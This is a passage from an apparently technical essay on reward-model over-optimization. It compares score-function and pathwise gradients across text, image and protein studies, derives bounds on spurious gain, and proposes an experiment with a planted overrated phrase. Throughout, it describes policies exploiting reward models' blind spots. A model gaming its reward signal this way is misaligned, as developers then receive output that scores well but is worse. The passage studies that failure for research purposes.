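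Best-of-$N$ sampling also exploited the reward model, although it uses no gradient and changes no weights. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ both to improve the text and to damage it. It therefore looks safer when measured by spurious gain per nat of KL divergence, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

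They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. Policy changes unrelated to the reward also increase the divergence. This could easily distort a comparison of gradients, because noisy score-function updates make many such changes. The score-function method would then show less spurious gain per nat, but also less real gain.

Some of the spurious gain doesn't depend on how the policy finds high-scoring texts. Suppose the score equals the quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting texts by their score then gives

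$$\Delta r=\Delta\hat r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, 20% of any gain in score is spurious. But in this model, real quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues think quality falls in practice mainly because optimization produces texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the two gradients differ in their trade-off between score and quality, the difference is most likely to appear on such texts.

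### Limits that apply to any policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on real improvement that does not depend on the training method. Suppose the quality of the reference model's texts is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy $K$ nats away, a standard inequality gives, for any $t>0$,

$$\Delta r\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

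The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta r\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The same derivation applies to the reward model's error, $\hat r-r$. If the errors on the reference model's texts are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the spurious gain is at most $s\sqrt{2K}$, or about $4.5s$ when $K$ is 10 nats. This limit holds for both gradients, though one may come closer to it than the other. A rare text with a very large error, such as the exploit in the three-text example, breaks the normality assumption and allows a larger spurious gain.

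Aouad and colleagues also show that when the reward model is trained on $M$ comparisons, the real gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the comparisons contain no information about responses outside the data, so choosing such a response gains nothing on average. Even with $p=1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

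They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the highest gold score reached by best-of-$N$ sampling fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so that experiment provides little evidence for one over the other. They found a similar pattern when they reweighted sampled texts to approximate the KL optimum. They did not train a policy, so their results describe the point both gradients would lead towards, not how fast each would get there.

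### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect judgments on the policy's new texts during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also make the errors worse. The policy's texts become training data for the next reward model, so the policy affects its own future rewards. They show that a policy that took this into account would maximize

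$$\tilde r(y)=\hat r(y)+\langle\bar g,\,I(y)\rangle$$

where $I(y)$ is the change in the reward model's weights when text $y$ counts slightly more in its training, and $\bar g$ is the slope of the average reward with respect to those weights. For a text that the reward model overrates, the second term can reduce the reward because retraining would correct the error.

Standard methods such as REINFORCE and PPO leave this term out. In Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, the policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the policy's outputs reinforces the errors. In their small-scale experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the real objective. They report that adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the exploitation in a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

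The missing term comes from retraining the reward model, not from how the policy's gradient passes through tokens, so a pathwise method that treated the reward model as fixed would omit it too. Updating the scorer has helped with both score-function and pathwise gradients, as with Chi and colleagues' GRPO-trained student and Han and colleagues' flow model.

### Image models, where both gradients are available

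Image diffusion models allow a closer comparison. They refine random noise into an image over many steps, and each step usually adds fresh Gaussian noise. Both gradients therefore work, as in the steering-wheel example. DDPO uses the score function, while DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate the reward through the steps.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT and compared it with DDPO. The reward was a network's prediction of how attractive people would find an image, on a scale of 1 to 10. DDPO needed 50,000 reward evaluations to reach a score of 7.4. DRaFT was much more sample-efficient, and became more so when it backpropagated through only the last refinement step. A version with a less noisy gradient was more efficient still. The DDPO figures came from its developers, because the results in their original paper were produced with faulty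 code.

The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* reports similar advantages for pathwise methods. AlignProp could train a model to draw exactly two of an object, which is difficult for ordinary diffusion models. LaSRO, which learns a differentiable substitute for rewards that have no derivative, did better than DDPO and was more stable on models that generate an image in two steps. The survey also warns that optimizing a reward model directly is risky when the reward model is imperfect.

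These results support a claim about speed. A pathwise method that reaches a high score with fewer samples will probably also start exploiting the reward model's errors with fewer samples. But comparing scores cannot show which method produces better images at the same score. Testing that would require a separate judge to compare images from checkpoints of both methods with equal scores.

Even the speed result is hard to apply to text, because images and text differ in several ways. Two pixel values can be mixed to give another valid pixel value, which is not true of tokens. Many tiny changes to an image can together raise its score without a visible difference, while the smallest possible change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token. So images may be easier to exploit with any estimator.

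The score function is also harder to use with images, for the same reason as in Han and colleagues' flow model, so the pathwise gradient may have a smaller advantage for an ordinary language model. And DRaFT could skip most of the backward pass because even the last refinement step changes the whole image, whereas the last step of a language model adds only one token.

### Outputs, estimators and the length of training

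People who argue that discreteness protects against exploitation often don't separate the effects of discrete outputs, the gradient estimator and the amount of optimization. The table compares cases in which these factors differ.

| Case | Final output | Use of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of $N$, Gao and colleagues | Real tokens | Selection, no training | Quality rose, then fell |
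| PPO on Reddit summaries | Real tokens | Score function | Quality rose, then fell |
| Gwern's tunes | Real tokens | Score function | Repeated notes and phrases |
| DRAKES without a KL penalty | Real amino acids | Pathwise | All designs predicted stable, 34.1% predicted to fold correctly |
| GRADE-STE | Real tokens | Pathwise | 10 to 12 nats, no separate judge |
| Soft prompts for CLIP | Soft tokens | Backpropagation | Worse pictures than token prompts |

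Discrete outputs do not prevent exploitation, since it occurred with them under selection, score-function gradients and pathwise gradients. They may reduce it by limiting the texts that a policy can use, as the CLIP prompts suggest. Any such protection comes from the output format, so it would remain if the policy were trained with a straight-through gradient, whose forward pass also uses real tokens.

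The amount of optimization could explain most of the apparent difference between estimators. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A pathwise run and a score-function run of equal length can end at very different distances from the reference model, as GRADE-STE and REINFORCE did in Nel's experiment.

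The size of each update may also matter. Gao and colleagues report that PPO's limit on each update seemed to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. In their experiments, the explicit penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

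On current evidence, discreteness probably delays exploitation by making optimization slower and noisier. There is no good evidence that it gives better text at the same reward-model score. The delay is somewhat useful because it leaves developers more time to notice a falling gold score or strange samples. But a developer using a faster method could save and test the policy more often, which would take little compute compared with training.

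### Separating the explanations in an experiment

An experiment on text could test two types of reward model input with each of two types of gradient, giving four versions. In all four, the policy would continue from real tokens, and any pathwise gradient between positions would use straight-through derivatives.

| Gradient | Reward model reads real tokens | Reward model reads soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
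| Score function | RLOO | Score function of the Gumbel noise, as in SofT-GRPO |
| Pathwise | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Plain Gumbel-softmax |

If the score function protects against exploitation, both policies in the first row should produce better text than those in the second at the same reward-model score. If real tokens protect against it, the policies in the left column should do better than those in the right. All four policies would write real tokens in the final test.

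Each version should run at several learning rates, so that some runs reach a given KL divergence in few steps and others in many. This would separate the effect of training length from that of the estimator. With three learning rates and three random seeds, the experiment needs 36 runs.

A gold reward model from a different model family could label the comparisons and score the results, with some human ratings as a further check. The analysis should compare gold scores at equal KL divergence, at equal reward-model score and, where the runs overlap, at equal values of both. If the curves of gold score against reward-model score coincide, the gradients differ only in speed.

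A smaller task could separate bias from noise. If answers have three tokens and each token comes from a list of 50, there are 125,000 possible answers, and both reward models can score all of them for a given prompt. Computing the policy's probabilities for all the answers requires its predictions in only 2,551 contexts, so the program can compute the exact gradient and KL divergence. One run would use the exact gradient, and another would add noise as large as the score-function estimator's. Comparing these runs would show the effect of noise alone, and comparing the exact gradient with a relaxation that has little noise would show the effect of bias.

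The experiment should also include a planted error, such as a harmless phrase that the reward model learns to overrate. Researchers could choose phrases that the reference model writes once in 100, 10,000 and a million texts, and count the samples each method needs before each phrase becomes common. If the phrases' probabilities stayed fixed during training, a run of 4,000 texts, the length of Nel's runs, would have a 33% chance of sampling the one-in-10,000 phrase and a 0.4% chance of sampling the one-in-a-million phrase. With the two million texts that Ziegler and colleagues used, the chance for the rarest phrase would be 86%.
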